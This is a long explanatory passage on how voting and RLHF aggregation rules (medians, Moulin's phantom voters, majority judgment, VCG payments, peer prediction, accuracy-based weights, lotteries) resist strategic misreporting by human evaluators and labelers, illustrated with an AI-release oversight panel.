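Stronger forms of rescaling bring back the need to abandon a favorite. If the organizer gives each evaluator ten points to divide among the options, giving a point to a second choice means taking it from the first. The extremal ballots then put all ten points on one option, and Nuñez and Laslier's result implies that the rule works like plurality in a large election.

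Something similar happens if the organizer standardizes each evaluator's scores to have the same average and spread, as statisticians often do to make ratings comparable. Suppose one of C's supporters only wants B to finish ahead of A. A ballot of 10 for C, 10 for B and 0 for A puts B ahead of A by 2.12 standard units, and lowering C's score to 5 increases the gap to 2.45. The supporter therefore helps B more by placing C below it, which plain score voting never requires.

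A coarse scale also limits exaggeration, because it leaves less room between an honest grade and an extreme one. Nuñez and Laslier offer their results as a reason real elections rarely ask for detailed grades. If strategic voters will use only the extremes anyway, finer grades mainly give them an advantage over people who answer honestly.

But with few grades, the outcome depends a lot on how honest evaluators round. Suppose the 98 mild voters in Darlington's example think A is worth 60 and B is worth 59, and the organizer switches to approval ballots. If they all approve everything worth at least 50, they approve both options, and the last voter makes B the winner by 99 to 98. To defeat B, the mild voters have to draw the line between two options they consider almost equal. Darlington objects to approval voting partly because a voter who approves two options has no influence if those two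 turn out to be the leading ones.

Rounding matters on the panel too. If members approve every option they grade at 6 or more, B gets 7 approvals, A gets 4 and C gets 2, and A's supporters can make A win by withdrawing their approval from B. If members approve everything they grade at 5 or more, B's supporters also approve C, which then has 5 approvals, and the same maneuver makes C win. A coarser scale also makes it less clear what counts as a misreport. A's supporters are hard to call dishonest in either case, since someone who grades B at 6 could reasonably approve it or not.

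### Fitting a reward model to scores

A developer who collects scores can fit a reward model by least squares. If $n$ labelers give a response the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the fit chooses the reward $r$ that minimizes the sum of squared differences, $\sum_i (r-s_i)^2$. At the minimum, $\sum_i (r-s_i)=0$, so $r$ is the average score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for labelers with different values, assuming that the scores are honest and the model can give any response any reward. Under these assumptions, each response's reward equals its average worth to the labelers.

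Comparisons don't generally achieve this. In the earlier example with responses P, Q and R, a model fitted to comparisons ranked Q first, although P's average worth was 6 and Q's was only 2.8. A least-squares fit to honest scores would rank P first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the difference by showing that a response's average win rate equals the share of responses that a labeler likes less, averaged over all labelers. If a labeler already prefers a response to nearly all the others, making it even better for that labeler hardly changes its win rate. Comparisons therefore tend to give very strong likes and dislikes less weight than scores do. Whether that is bad depends on who has the strong feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues think scores would serve the low-income students better, but they warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

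The same property makes scores more vulnerable to exaggeration. Suppose 40 labelers judge two responses. Thirty-six think $b$ is one point better than $a$, and the other four think $a$ is one point better. Honest scores put $b$ ahead by 0.8 points on average. If the four instead score $a$ at 10 and $b$ at 0, $a$ moves ahead by 0.1 points.

If the same labelers only say which response is better, and answer consistently, $b$ wins 90% of the comparisons. The four who prefer $a$ already say so every time, so they can't exaggerate. If answers are noisy, a labeler can exaggerate by pretending to be more certain than they are. But even if the four always choose $a$, they can reverse the result only if the other 36 choose $b$ less than about 56% of the time.

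Scores have one advantage over comparisons. With comparisons, an evaluator can bury a response by ranking it below a third one, because the fit puts all the responses on a single scale. With scores, a fully flexible least-squares fit sets each response's reward from that response's scores alone, so a false score for Z can't change the order of X and Y. A real reward model is less flexible and generalizes between responses, so false scores for one response probably affect the rewards of similar ones.

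A developer may not need scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, comparisons rank responses by their average worth if opinions vary around that average independently and in the same way for every response. Comparisons and added scores can produce different rankings when some responses matter far more to a few people than to everyone else. Honest scores are most valuable in those cases, but that is also when a developer will find it hardest to tell an honest extreme score from an exaggerated one.

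## The view that grades should be combined by their median

When a panel adds up scores, an evaluator who exaggerates usually moves the total in the direction they want. Some theorists would keep the graded ballot but replace the total with the median, the middle grade when all are listed in order. If the nine members grade honestly, the medians are 0 for A (release), 6 for B (release with limits) and 5 for C (withhold), so B wins.

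### Why exaggeration fails

Suppose five evaluators grade one AI response at 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. The median is 6. The evaluator who gave a 7 would like the final grade to be higher, but raising the 7 to a 10 leaves the median at 6, because the 7 was already above it. This evaluator can change the median only by reporting a grade below 6, which would lower it. Similarly, the evaluators who gave 3 and 5 would like a lower final grade but can only raise it, and the one who gave 6 already has the result they want.

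If the organizer averaged the grades, changing the 7 to a 10 would raise the result from 6 to 6.6. The median depends only on which grades are above it and which are below, not on how far away they are. Under the median, an evaluator who wants the final grade to be as close as possible to their own view therefore does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report.

### Moulin's theorem

The same reasoning works for any options that lie along a line, such as tax rates or release dates. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that evaluators may submit any ranking. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, avoided the theorem by allowing only single-peaked preferences. A person's preferences are single-peaked if, of any two options on the same side of their favorite, they prefer the one closer to it. They may rank options on opposite sides either way. Elkind,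 Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, give the example of a politician whose favorite income tax rate is 20%. It would be surprising if this politician preferred 70% to 40%.

Moulin's theorem covers rules that treat all $n$ evaluators alike and never choose an option when everyone prefers some other one. Such a rule is strategyproof for single-peaked preferences exactly when it has the form

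$$\text{median}(p_1,\dots,p_n,\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{n-1}),$$

where $p_1,\dots,p_n$ are the evaluators' reported favorites and $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{n-1}$ are values that the organizer fixes in advance. Theorists often call these fixed values phantom voters.

For example, five reviewers must decide how many weeks to test an AI system before its release, from 0 to 15. Their favorites are 2, 4, 5, 8 and 12 weeks. The organizer has four phantoms to place.

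| Phantoms | Result | What the rule amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 15, 15 | 5 weeks | The median favorite wins |
| 15, 15, 15, 15 | 12 weeks | The longest test that anyone wants wins |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 weeks | 7 weeks stands unless all five want more or all five want less |
| 3, 6, 9, 12 | 6 weeks | The result is close to the average favorite, 6.2 weeks |

All four rules are strategyproof, so an organizer who worries about releasing a system too early can build in caution without giving anyone a reason to lie. Groups can't manipulate these rules either. Moulin's proof considered only rules that ask for each person's favorite, but Elkind and colleagues report later work showing that any strategyproof rule in this setting under which any option can win uses only those favorites. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proves versions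 of the theorem for any set of points on the line, so the result holds whether or not reviewers may choose fractions of a week.

The nine-member panel fits the theorem if the options are ordered A, B, C, because every member's preferences are then single-peaked. Four members favor A, three favor B and two favor C, so the median favorite, the fifth of nine, is B. B also beats both rivals head to head, although the plurality rule elected A from the same single-pick ballots. The two members who favor C no longer have a reason to vote for B instead, because the median would still be B.

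This depends on no member ranking a middle option below the options on both sides of it. Suppose four members pick A, one picks B and four pick C, so B is the median and wins. One of A's supporters thinks that B, a limited release, combines the dangers of releasing with the drawbacks of withholding, and so ranks A first, C second and B last. If this member falsely picks C, C becomes the median and the member gets their second choice instead of their last.

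An organizer can check for this problem by looking at last choices. With single-peaked preferences, only the options at the two ends of the line can be anyone's last choice, so if each of three options is someone's last choice, no ordering of them makes the preferences single-peaked. The 23-voter example from Conitzer and colleagues fails for a different reason. It contains a majority cycle, and Elkind and colleagues prove that an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences can't produce one.

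### Majority judgment

Grades on a scale can also be ordered along a line, and Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki used this in 2007 to design a voting method called majority judgment. Each evaluator grades every option on a short scale of words, such as "Great, Good, Average, Poor, Terrible", and the option with the highest median grade wins. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) defines this median, called the majority-grade, as the highest grade that an absolute majority approves. With an even number of evaluators, that is the lower of the two middle grades.

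The method began as a way to grade wines, according to *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (2023). The paper also gives a simple argument for using the median as the grade. With an odd number of judges, a majority would find any higher grade too high, and a majority would find any lower grade too low.

Ties are common on a short scale. To break them, the organizer removes one median grade from each tied option and compares the new medians, repeating this until the medians differ. An option with grades 2, 5, 6, 7 and 9 produces the sequence 6, 5, 7, 2, 9. An option with grades 1, 6, 6, 8 and 8 also starts with 6, but its next median is 6 instead of 5, so it wins.

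### An accurate grade or a preferred winner

An evaluator who cares about each option's grade does best by grading honestly. A wine judge may be such an evaluator, since each bottle will carry its own grade. Panel members usually care about which option wins, so a misreport can benefit them even if it makes a grade less accurate.

Suppose three judges grade options X and Y as follows.

| Judge | X | Y |
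|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 6 | 9 |
| Third | 9 | 8 |
| Median | 6 | 8 |

Y wins by 8 to 6. The third judge prefers X and cuts Y's grade from 8 to 0. Y's median falls to 5, and X wins by 6 to 5. As a grader, this judge has done badly, because Y's median was exactly the 8 they thought it deserved. As a supporter of X, they have got what they wanted. (Any grade for Y below 6 would have worked, so the judge could have told a much smaller lie.)

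Medians still limit what one evaluator can do. Suppose an evaluator honestly grades X above Y, but Y has the higher median. The evaluator can lower Y's median only if their honest grade for Y is at or above it. Their grade for X is then already above X's median, so raising it has no effect. Similarly, they can raise X's median only if their honest grade for X is at or below it. Their grade for Y is then already below Y's median, so lowering it has no effect. The evaluator may therefore be able to raise X's median or lower Y's, but never both, whereas if the panel adds scores, the same evaluator can often raise X's total and lower Y's.

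This limit protects the nine-member panel completely. When the panel added scores, A's four supporters could make A win by cutting B's score from 6 to 0. With medians, the same cut lowers B's median to 4, and C wins with 5, the result these four like least. No other grades would help them, since the five zeros from the other members keep A's median at 0, and those members' grades for B are all at least 4. C's two supporters can't gain by misreporting either, because they already grade C above its median and B below its median.

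In a large election, the protection may be slight. Darlington constructs landslides in which one candidate leads by 10%, and finds that 1.4% of voters can reverse the result under majority judgment, compared with 1% under score voting. Each voter who moves a grade from above the median to below it shifts the median by one place in the ordered grades. That shift can change the median by several points on a small panel, as the third judge found, but usually changes it very little in a large electorate. A small organized group can still move the median many places, which may be enough to reverse the result if the two candidates' medians are close.

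### Ignored majorities and harmful participation

Critics object that an option can lose on medians even when an overwhelming majority prefers it. Suppose 49 of 99 voters grade X at 10 and Y at 9, another 49 grade X at 2 and Y at 1, and the last voter grades X at 3 and Y at 8. Y's median is 8 and X's is 3, so Y wins, although 98 voters prefer X. If the grades were added instead, X would win by 591 to 498.

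One reply is that the evaluators were asked how good each option is, and at least half gave Y an 8 or better, while nearly half gave X only a 2. Judging each option separately also has an advantage over head-to-head majorities, because adding or withdrawing a third option doesn't change the medians of the other two as long as people grade by a fixed standard. The example is also rather artificial, since the result depends on the only voter in the middle of a deeply divided electorate. If all 99 voters graded X one point above Y, X's median would be one point higher too.

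But this reply assumes that voters will accept the result. If one of the 49 voters who graded Y at 9 gave it a 0 instead, Y's median would drop from 8 to 1, and X would win. Darlington argues that majority judgment almost forces voters to be insincere. That seems too strong for the nine-member panel, where no group can gain by misreporting, but it fairly describes the situation of these 49 voters.

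Another objection is that a judge can get a worse result by taking part. Suppose three judges grade X at 1, 6 and 7 and Y at 1, 5 and 9, so X wins with a median of 6 to Y's 5. Two more judges, who both think X is slightly better, then join and honestly grade X at 10 and Y at 9. X's median rises to 7, but Y's rises to 9, so Y wins. The two new judges would have done better to abstain or to give Y a 0.

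A rule that every member must vote, like the one for panels of Meta's Oversight Board, prevents strategic absence but not the low grade for Y. Another reply is to use the linear median, which *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) recommends. On a scale from 0 to 100, it is the highest $g$ such that at least $g$% of evaluators give a grade of $g$ or higher. It is the rule with evenly spaced phantoms from the last row of the testing example, where 6 weeks is 40% of the maximum and 40% of the reviewers wanted at least that long. The linear median is strategyproof, and taking part never hurts someone who wants a single grade to be close to their own view.

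The linear median doesn't solve the problem when two options compete. Suppose four evaluators grade X at 51, 51, 51 and 0, and Y at 90, 90, 0 and 0. X wins by 51 to 50. If a fifth evaluator honestly grades X at 100 and Y at 90, X stays at 51 but Y rises to 60, so Y now wins even though the fifth evaluator prefers X.

The objection that the median loses information about strong preferences is harder to answer. In the earlier example about the Pell Grant, suppose the 80 customers grade leaving the grant out at 6 and mentioning it at 5, while the 20 students grade leaving it out at 1 and mentioning it at 10. If these grades are honest, the totals favor mentioning the grant by 600 to 500, but the medians favor leaving it out by 6 to 5. The students can't change the medians, whether they grade honestly or exaggerate.

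### Trimmed averages

A trimmed average is a compromise between the mean and the median. The organizer drops the same number of grades from the top and bottom and averages the rest, as some sports do with judges' marks. *Deepest Voting* (2021) likewise treats the mean and the median as members of a wider family of rules for summarizing grades.

Trimming stops an evaluator with an extreme view from gaining by exaggerating, but an evaluator with a moderate view can still gain. If the organizer drops one grade from each end of 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9, the trimmed average is 6. The evaluators who gave 3 and 9 gain nothing by giving more extreme grades. But if the one who gave 7 reports a 10 instead, the organizer drops the 10 and counts the 9. The result rises to about 6.7, slightly more than the 6.6 that the same lie would produce with a plain average.

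The result also depends on how many people exaggerate. On the nine-member panel, B wins at every level of trimming if members grade honestly. The next table shows what happens when all four of A's supporters lower their grades for B to 0.

| Grades dropped from each end | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.9 | A |
| 1 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.6 | A |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 | A |
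| 3 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | A and C tie |
| 4 (median) | 0 | 4 | 5 | C |

Dropping one or two grades from each end doesn't help, because four people are exaggerating together and some of their zeros remain. The exaggeration surely backfires only when the organizer trims all the way to the median. Trimming therefore works better for removing one eccentric or biased grade than for discouraging a faction. An organizer who wants a single grade near the average, and wants evaluators to have no incentive to misreport, would do better with evenly spaced phantom grades.

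### Medians of learned rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the median to RLHF with a method they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of values that makes the observed data most probable. As in the examples with Ana and Ben, each labeler puts a weight on each feature of a response. The method has four steps.

1. *Estimate each labeler's weights separately.* From one labeler's comparisons, the developer finds the weights that make those answers most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.
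2. *Build a confidence set around each estimate.* The set contains all the weights that are reasonably consistent with the labeler's answers. It shrinks as the labeler answers more comparisons, and it is widest for combinations of features that the comparisons rarely tested.
3. *Take medians feature by feature.* The developer picks one set of weights from each labeler's confidence set and takes the median weight for each feature. Repeating this for every possible pick gives the full range of medians consistent with the data.
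4. *Choose cautiously.* For each way the model could behave, the developer finds its worst value over that range of medians, then picks the behavior whose worst value is highest.

Suppose the developer can set a model's brevity and warmth anywhere from −1 to 1. The weights for brevity and warmth are $(1,-0.2)$ for Ana, $(-0.2,1)$ for Ben and $(0.5,0.5)$ for Carla. If the developer knows these weights and adds them up, both totals are positive, so the model will be as brief and as warm as possible. But Ana, who slightly dislikes warmth, can claim a weight of −2 for it, which makes the total for warmth negative and the model cold. With medians, her claim has no effect, because the median weight for warmth is 0.5 whether she reports −0.2 or −2.

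When the developer knows the weights exactly, only the sign of each median matters, because the best model sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. With an odd number of labelers, this amounts to a majority vote between two options on each feature. A labeler who reports the wrong sign can only make that feature worse for themselves, so the method is exactly strategyproof. When labelers answer without noise, standard RLHF approaches a similar strategyproof rule, which *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* calls voting by issues.

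With estimated weights, the method is only approximately strategyproof. Suppose the median weight for warmth is estimated to lie between −0.1 and 0.3. The worst-case value is −0.1 for a warm model, −0.3 for a cold one and 0 for a neutral one, so the cautious choice is neutral. A labeler who likes warmth may be able to get a warm model by exaggerating enough to push the whole range above zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that such exaggeration does not harm social welfare, since it preserves the sign of the labeler's real preference and protects it from estimation error.

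They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, labeler $i$ can gain by misreporting at most

$$\text{const}\cdot\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of labelers and $n$ the number of comparisons each labeler answers. The coverage number $\kappa_i$ is large when labeler $i$'s comparisons give little information about some way the model could behave. Labelers can't affect it, because the developer chooses the comparisons. Four times as many comparisons cut the bound in half.

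If the labelers are honest, their average welfare falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\text{const}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+\text{const}\cdot k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the least informative labeler's comparisons cover the best model. The left term is the loss from using a median instead of an average, and the right term is the loss from estimating weights from limited data. The same bound holds if each labeler follows any strategy that is best for them regardless of what the others do.

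These bounds are loose at realistic sizes. With 10 features, 40 labelers, 1,000 comparisons each and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand term is about 5 before multiplying by the constant and $\kappa^*$. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 2.7 million comparisons per labeler. The method may do far better than its worst case, but the paper has no experiments that test this.

The left term also depends on the median weight being close to the average weight. Kleine Buening and colleagues derive this from random sampling, but sampling isn't enough if opinion is skewed. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of customers assign a weight of −1 to mentioning the grant and 20% assign it a weight of 9. The average weight is 1 and the median is −1, and recruiting more labelers from the same population won't close that gap. The welfare guarantee is believable where opinions spread fairly evenly around the average,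 but not where a minority cares far more than everyone else.

### When features can't vary independently

The method also assumes that the developer can set each feature without affecting the others. Formally, the average feature values that different models can achieve must fill a box, so one model must be able to reach the highest average on every feature at once. This assumption turns the problem into a separate vote on each feature, and it exempts the method from the theorem that strategyproof training can lose all but $1/k$ of the best social welfare.

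Suppose instead that the developer must choose between two responses from the earlier examples, $a$ with features $(1/2,1/2)$ and $b$ with features $(3/4,0)$, so more warmth means less brevity. Three new labelers have known weights for the two features.

| Labeler | Brevity | Warmth | Worth of $a$ | Worth of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10 | 4 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Eli | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Fay | 5 | 7 | 6 | 3.75 |
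| Median weights | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 3.75 |

$a$ is better by the median weights. Dana likes warmth but prefers $b$, so she claims that warmth is worth nothing to her. The median weight for warmth falls from 4 to 1, which lowers the value of $a$ to 3, and the developer chooses $b$. Dana gains 0.5, while the total worth to the three labelers falls from 16 to 15. She has done the same thing as the judge who lowered Y's grade to help X. If the developer could produce a response with brevity of 3/4 and warmth of 1/2, all three labelers would prefer it to both $a$ and $b$, and Dana would have no reason to lie.

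Real features often conflict in this way. A shorter answer usually leaves out detail, and a model that refuses more dangerous requests may also refuse some harmless ones. The assumption fails completely when a panel must choose one of several options, since choosing B rules out A and C. Kleine Buening and colleagues use that situation to prove their theorem about lost welfare. They give each option its own feature, so a model can have one only by giving up the others.

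## The view that honesty needs payments, adjustable weights or lotteries

When an organizer only collects reports and counts them, an evaluator faces no penalty for a successful misreport. Dana got the response she preferred by hiding her liking for warmth, and she bore none of Fay's much larger loss. Some researchers would therefore change the consequences of misreporting. An organizer could charge evaluators for the loss they cause, reduce the influence of those who prove inaccurate, or leave the choice partly to chance.

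### Charging for the loss a report causes

The best-known payment scheme is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, which takes its name from three economists who published its parts between 1961 and 1973. Each evaluator reports what every option is worth to them in money, and the option with the highest total wins. The organizer then charges each evaluator for the loss that their report causes the others. If $b_j(x)$ is the worth that evaluator $j$ reports for option $x$, and $x^*$ is the winner, evaluator $i$ pays

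$$c_i=\max_x\sum_{j\neq i}b_j(x)-\sum_{j\neq i}b_j(x^*).$$

Suppose Gail, Hugo and Iris must choose between X and Y.

| Evaluator | Worth of X | Worth of Y | Best total for the other two | Their total under X | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gail | $50 | $0 | $40 (from Y) | $0 | $40 |
| Hugo | $0 | $30 | $50 (from X) | $50 | $0 |
| Iris | $0 | $10 | $50 (from X) | $50 | $0 |

X wins by $50 to $40. Gail pays $40 for a result worth $50 to her, so she is $10 better off than if Y had won. She couldn't pay less by claiming less, because X would still cost her $40 unless her claim fell below $40, and then Y would win.

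Hugo could make Y win by claiming that it is worth $45 to him. But Gail would then lose $50 and Iris would gain $10, so Hugo would owe $40 for a result worth only $30 to him. Each person's report helps decide which option wins, but the amount that person pays is calculated from the other people's reports.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule out honest reporting under the VCG rule, because the theorem covers cases where people may rank the outcomes in any order. Under the VCG rule, an outcome includes who pays what, and the rule assumes that everyone prefers to pay less, so some rankings are impossible.

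### Payments for human feedback

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, apply the rule to labelers who divide 100% among the possible answers to a question. In their example of a misreport, one labeler's real opinion is 60% for the first answer and 40% for the second, while everyone else gives them 20% and 80%. The developer takes the lowest percentage that anyone gave each answer and rescales these to add up to 100%. If the lone labeler reports honestly, the lowest percentages are 20% and 40%, which rescale to 33% and 67%. If that labeler claims 87% and 13% instead, the result is 60% and 40%, matching the labeler's real opinion.

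To prevent this, Park and colleagues measure how far the combined percentages are from each labeler's own, and charge each labeler for how much their report increases that distance for the others. They prove that each labeler then does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. They acknowledge that developers rarely charge labelers, and suggest that a government could do so through taxes or a company through negative payments. Their experiments test reward models for summarizing text and don't involve the charges.

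Charging seems more natural when the evaluators are customers. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a platform that trains one model for several groups, such as hospitals in the same city, which share the cost. Each group reports its size and a reward model that represents its preferences. The platform maximizes the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for moving far from the original model. Without payments, a group that sees some value in every response, but not equal value in all of them, can always gain by misreporting, for example by understating the value of the response it likes least.

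A VCG charge removes this gain, but calculating it takes a lot of computation. To measure how much a group's presence harms the others, the platform has to train another model without that group, so ten groups require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The platform could reuse models saved during the main run, which takes little extra computation but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or it could stop the extra runs early, which preserves the guarantee but may produce negative charges.

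The charges were tested on Llama 2, a language model from Meta, with two simulated groups. In one test, one group valued harmlessness and the other valued humor. A group that exaggerated its preferences got a model it liked better, but the charge always outweighed the gain. The results confirm that the calculation works on a real model, but they provide little evidence of how people would respond, because reward models stood in for both groups.

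Both proposals require evaluators to report numbers. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the numbers from pairwise comparisons. They prove that the most anyone can gain by lying is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons roughly halves it. They apply the method to an electricity market in which a grid operator pays households to shift heating or laundry to other hours.

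The method assumes that the operator knows how noisy each person's answers are. A developer who wrongly treated all labelers as equally noisy would give the decisive ones too much influence and would probably charge them too much.

### Budgets, wealth and collusion

VCG payments measure worth by willingness to pay, which depends on wealth. Suppose each of 80 well-off customers would pay $2 to have the admissions assistant leave out the Pell Grant, and each of 20 students would pay at most $5 to have it mentioned, because they have little money to spare. Leaving it out wins by $160 to $100, although everyone reports honestly and the students need the information badly. VCG also guarantees honesty only if people can afford their charges. If Gail had only $20, she couldn't safely report that X is worth $50 to her.

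Giving everyone the same allowance of artificial credits would remove the inequality. But credits discourage exaggeration only if people have something else to spend them on, such as later decisions.

The organizer also can't return Gail's $40 to the group. If Hugo and Iris shared it, Hugo could claim that Y is worth $39 to him, which would raise Gail's charge to $49 without changing the winner. The rule also protects only against people who lie on their own. If Hugo and Iris both claim that Y is worth $100, Y wins and neither pays anything, because Y would still have won if either report were removed.

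Payments would probably defeat the purpose on an oversight panel, because a company that wants its system released could give a friendly member the money to outbid the others.

### Paying for agreement with others

A developer could instead pay labelers for good answers, but often has no answer key. Peer prediction uses other labelers' answers as a substitute for the key. The simplest version pays a labeler whenever their answer matches a colleague's. This fails when labelers expect to be in the minority, because someone who dislikes a response but thinks most colleagues approve of it can expect to earn more by approving too.

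According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), the original proposal by Miller and colleagues required the organizer to know in advance how people's judgments are correlated. Later schemes avoid this by using answers to many questions. Some pay a bonus when two people agree on the same question and subtract a penalty when their answers to different questions agree. For someone who approves everything, the bonuses and penalties cancel out on average.

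*Carrot and Stick* (2024) adapts the idea to comparisons. One labeler compares X with Y, a colleague compares a third response, Z, with Y, and another colleague compares Z with X. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the labeler says that X is better and −1 if they say that Y is. Let $s_j$ be 1 if the first colleague prefers Z to Y, let $s_k$ be 1 if the second colleague prefers Z to X, and let each be −1 otherwise. The labeler receives

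$$s_is_j-s_is_k.$$

A labeler who honestly prefers X to Y has some reason to think that others like X too, and therefore to expect Z to beat Y more often than it beats X. If the labeler expects Z to beat Y 60% of the time and to beat X 40% of the time, saying X is better earns 0.4 on average, and saying Y is better loses 0.4.

The scheme relies on people's preferences being noisy versions of one shared ranking. That is plausible when labelers judge the accuracy of a summary, but not when their values conflict. A labeler who prefers X and knows that most colleagues prefer Y would expect the two percentages to be reversed. They would then gain 0.4 by lying and lose 0.4 by being honest, so the scheme rewards members of a known minority for hiding their opinions.

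Collusion is another weakness. If everyone gives the opposite of their honest answer, the products in the formula stay the same, so the payments don't change either. Theorists allow for this in their definitions. In *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), for example, a scheme is strongly truthful if honesty pays more than every other joint strategy except those that consistently relabel the answers.

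Labelers could earn even more by agreeing always to prefer the shorter response, since they would then never contradict each other. Each answer would earn 2 points if Z's length falls between those of X and Y and nothing otherwise, which averages 0.67 if the lengths are random. Honest labelers would average only about 0.31 if they share one order of preference, make errors equally often on every pair and agree 73% of the time, the rate among InstructGPT's labelers.

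Peer prediction is more convincing as a remedy for carelessness than for deliberate misreporting. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) describes a scheme in which no equilibrium pays more than honesty, and answering without the effort to form an opinion pays strictly less. But these results concern people who care only about their payment. A labeler who wants to change the model would weigh the payment against how much they value that change, which the developer doesn't know.

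### Influence that depends on past accuracy

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, object that payments involve complicated billing, and propose to adjust labelers' influence instead. In each round, perhaps once a week, every labeler reports the probability that one response is better than another. The developer trains the model on a weighted average of these reports, releases it and observes which responses customers actually prefer. Labeler $i$'s weight then changes from $w_i^t$ to

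$$w_i^{t+1}=w_i^t\left(1-\alpha\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat p_{ij}-p_j)^2\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of comparisons in the round, $\hat p_{ij}$ is the labeler's reported probability, $p_j$ is 1 or 0 depending on the customers' preference, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly the weights change.

Suppose a labeler thinks there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer the first response. An honest report has an expected squared error of $0.7\times0.3^2+0.3\times0.7^2=0.21$. Reporting 100% to pull the average upward raises this to 0.30. For five labelers and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets $\alpha$ at about 0.12. A labeler who exaggerates like this in every round would end up with about a third of an honest labeler's expected weight.

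Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, which is the total squared error of the combined reports minus that of the most accurate labeler, whom the developer can identify only afterward. Plain averaging can make regret grow in proportion to time. Suppose one labeler always predicts the customers' preference correctly and with certainty, and another always reports 50%. Their average is off by 0.25 every time, for a squared error of 0.0625. Regret is 6.25 after 100 rounds and 625 after 10,000, because the uninformative labeler keeps half the influence forever. (Averaging can also beat every individual when people's errors cancel out, so this isn't inevitable.)

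With Hao and Duan's weights, regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. Multiplying the number of rounds by 100 raises this limit only tenfold, so the average regret per round approaches zero. Hao and Duan illustrate this with a simulation that uses random numbers for both the labelers' preferences and the customers' choices.

Hao and Duan also claim that the median fails to make labelers honest. This doesn't contradict Moulin's theorem, which assumes that evaluators want the result to be close to their own view, whereas Hao and Duan assume that each labeler wants the developer to choose that labeler's report. Each labeler therefore reports whatever number they expect the median to be.

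The assumption about motives also matters for Hao and Duan's own scheme. They prove that honesty is best for labelers who want as much weight as possible over time, but a labeler who cares about the model may want weight in order to influence it. Such a labeler could report accurately for months and then lie about the one topic that matters to them. In the example with a 70% probability, reporting 0% throughout a single round would reduce their later influence by about 6%, which they may accept.

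### What counts as a correct answer

Hao and Duan's scheme works only if somebody later discovers the right answer. Their follow-up, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), covers tasks where this is possible. Drivers tell a navigation service which of two traffic reports is right, and the service later checks their answers against road sensors, such as the nearly 40,000 detectors in California's pavements. Hao and Duan prove that regret still grows only with the square root of time, even in a version that receives feedback from only one worker per round. But they note that generic crowdsourcing tasks, such as those on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, have no such check.

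Most labeling for AI models resembles those generic tasks, so a developer needs some substitute for the truth. The 2024 version uses what customers turn out to prefer. A labeler who thinks the admissions assistant should mention the Pell Grant, but knows that most customers disagree, keeps more influence by predicting the majority's preference. The scheme then rewards labelers for honestly forecasting other people's opinions rather than reporting their own.

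*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes expert checks as the industry's usual method, and proposes checking whether each labeler's answers are consistent with one another instead. Expert checks suit labelers whose job is to apply the developer's standards, but penalize labelers asked for their own values. Consistency checks catch careless labelers, but a strategic labeler can lie consistently. *Users as Annotators* (2025) compares responses from two models, one of which the developer knows to be better, and gives more weight to users who prefer the better model's response. A user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style would lose influence.

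VCG payments don't need a correct answer, since they depend only on how much worse off each report leaves other people. The rule calculates that loss from the other people's reports, which is why Hugo and Iris could defeat it by lying together.

An oversight panel's reports may never be checked against outcomes. If the panel withholds an AI system, nobody finds out whether releasing it would have caused harm. Even when the outcome is visible, a panel that makes four decisions a year would need 25 years to complete 100 rounds.

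### Drawing one evaluator at random

Lotteries need neither money nor a later check. Under random dictatorship, the organizer draws one evaluator at random and follows that person's report. On the nine-member panel, A (release) would have a 44% chance of winning, B (release with limits) 33% and C (withhold) 22%. If one of C's supporters named B instead, they would have a one-in-nine chance of being drawn and getting an option they grade at 4 instead of one they grade at 10. They would lose 0.67 grade points on average, whatever the other eight members reported.

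In 1977, Gibbard proved that any strategyproof rule that turns rankings into chances of winning must be a lottery over simpler rules. Each of these simpler rules either depends on only one evaluator's ranking or can choose only between two fixed options.

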